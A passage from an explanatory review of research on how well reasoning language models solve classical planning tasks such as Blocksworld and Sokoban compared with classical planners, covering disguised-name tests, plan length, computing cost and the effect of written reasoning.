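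*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports an even more lopsided result, in which GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems and Fast Downward solved 13 within five minutes each. But the researchers chose the problems to be hard for classical planners, so the comparison is weak evidence about planning in general.

### What the disguise still costs

Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string, as in the hardest test from 2023. GPT-4.1 then solved no problems. DeepSeek-R1 solved 41% fewer than it had with the original names, GPT-5 solved 26% fewer, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6% fewer.

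Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the disguised domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure, for instance by noticing that an agent was pushing things around a grid. It could then have used what it remembered about these domains, but it never recognised the other four.

With the disguise, Gemini solved seven fewer tasks in the domains it failed to recognise (134, down from 141) and seven fewer in those it recognised (97, down from 104), a slightly larger proportional loss. If memory explained its success, the loss should have been larger in the unrecognised domains. Recognition may still have prevented a larger loss in the recognised domains, but Gemini evidently did not need it to succeed.

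This makes the strongest evidence from 2023 much less convincing. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) still cites the conclusion that neither larger models nor better reasoning makes planning reliable, but that conclusion is based only on evaluations of models from GPT-3 to models like o1. The sceptics have a stronger case on reliability. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 standard tasks, and without a validator a user could not tell which plans were wrong. A classical planner may run out of time, but any plan it produces is valid.

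### Long plans and their cost

Several of the valid plans have more than 200 steps, and GPT-5 wrote one with 1,729 steps for an elevator task. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* says the models solved Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks and wrote plans of up to 1,194 steps. However, 477 blocks is the size of the largest task in the benchmark, and 1,194 steps is the length of the longest Blocksworld plan found by LAMA, one of the classical planners. Corrêa and colleagues do not report that a model solved a task that large or wrote a Blocksworld plan that long.

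A long plan also doesn't necessarily require a difficult search. In Blocksworld, Gemini often puts every block on the table and then builds the goal from the bottom up. Each block needs at most two actions to come down and two to go back up, so n blocks take no more than 4n actions. This method always works, so the model only has to keep track of hundreds of moves without making a mistake. In Sokoban, by contrast, a box pushed into a corner is permanently stuck, so the model has to look ahead. Gemini solved 15 Sokoban tasks, seven fewer than Scorpion Maidu.

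Finding the shortest plan is much harder than finding any valid plan, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners are still decisively better at it.

The planners also need far less computing power. They typically solve a task within seconds on a single processor core, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory to run. Gemini used substantially more reasoning tokens on disguised tasks than on standard ones. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, a chain of thought at Gemini's limit of 65,536 tokens would cost $2.62, nearly as much as processing 800 solved trips without a cache.

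### Is it the reasoning or the model?

New models differ from old ones in size and training as well as in how long they reason. Corrêa and colleagues think training for reasoning probably explains why GPT-5 did so much better than GPT-4.1, but their experiment does not separate these causes.

Goebel and Zips tested two models with and without extended thinking. Extended thinking raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 54 to 59 problems and Gemini 2 Flash's from 22 to 33. The comparison probably understates the value of reasoning, because the prompt asked every model to justify each action in writing, so the models without extended thinking were reasoning too.

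Hou and Tang removed the written reasoning altogether and found a far larger effect. In their symbolic puzzles, a model must match five items with five values, given a list of forbidden pairs. Without written reasoning, the share of valid answers fell by 57 to 86 percentage points. Like trip planning, these puzzles require a combination that satisfies every constraint, though they are not planning problems in the strict sense.

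The same study offers some evidence of search. Many of the puzzles have several solutions, and Hou and Tang predicted in advance which solution a model would give if it always started with the item that had the fewest options left. When this rule and a search in name order led to different solutions, the three main models gave the rule's solution in 42% to 48% of their answers and the name-order solution in 11% to 16%. Hou and Tang stress that this describes the models' answers and not their internal computation. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that models only imitate how a solution looks.

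An odd result from La Malfa and colleagues may have the same explanation. GPT-5.4 averaged 28% on four classical planning tasks, including 7% on a disguised version of Logistics, while the smaller and older GPT-5-mini averaged 77%. GPT-5.4 is very unlikely to be the weaker model, but it may have answered with little or no reasoning. Its low scores would then reflect that setting rather than an inability to plan.

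### Longer prompts or newer models

The largest known gains in planning accuracy came with new models, not with longer prompts. Given the same two examples, GPT-4.1 solved 6% of Corrêa and colleagues' tasks, GPT-5 solved 57%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 68%. On the 2024 curves, the largest gain from adding examples was Gemini 1.5 Pro's rise from 2.7% to 39.9% on Trip Planning, and most of that rise came within the first five examples. The problems differ, so the sizes of the gains are not strictly comparable. But Corrêa and colleagues' tasks are much larger than the eight- and nine-block Blocksworld problems on which 70 examples of equal difficulty did not help.

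The new results leave open whether examples still help a model that reasons at length. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about a third of the tasks in Rovers and Sokoban, and its prompt contained no solved task from either domain. Adding one, ten and then 100 such tasks to the prompt would test this. The examples might not help, since a few worked examples have lowered the accuracy of some reasoning models in mathematics. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 are newer than the models in these planning tests and may already solve more of the tasks, so testing them would probably require harder ones.
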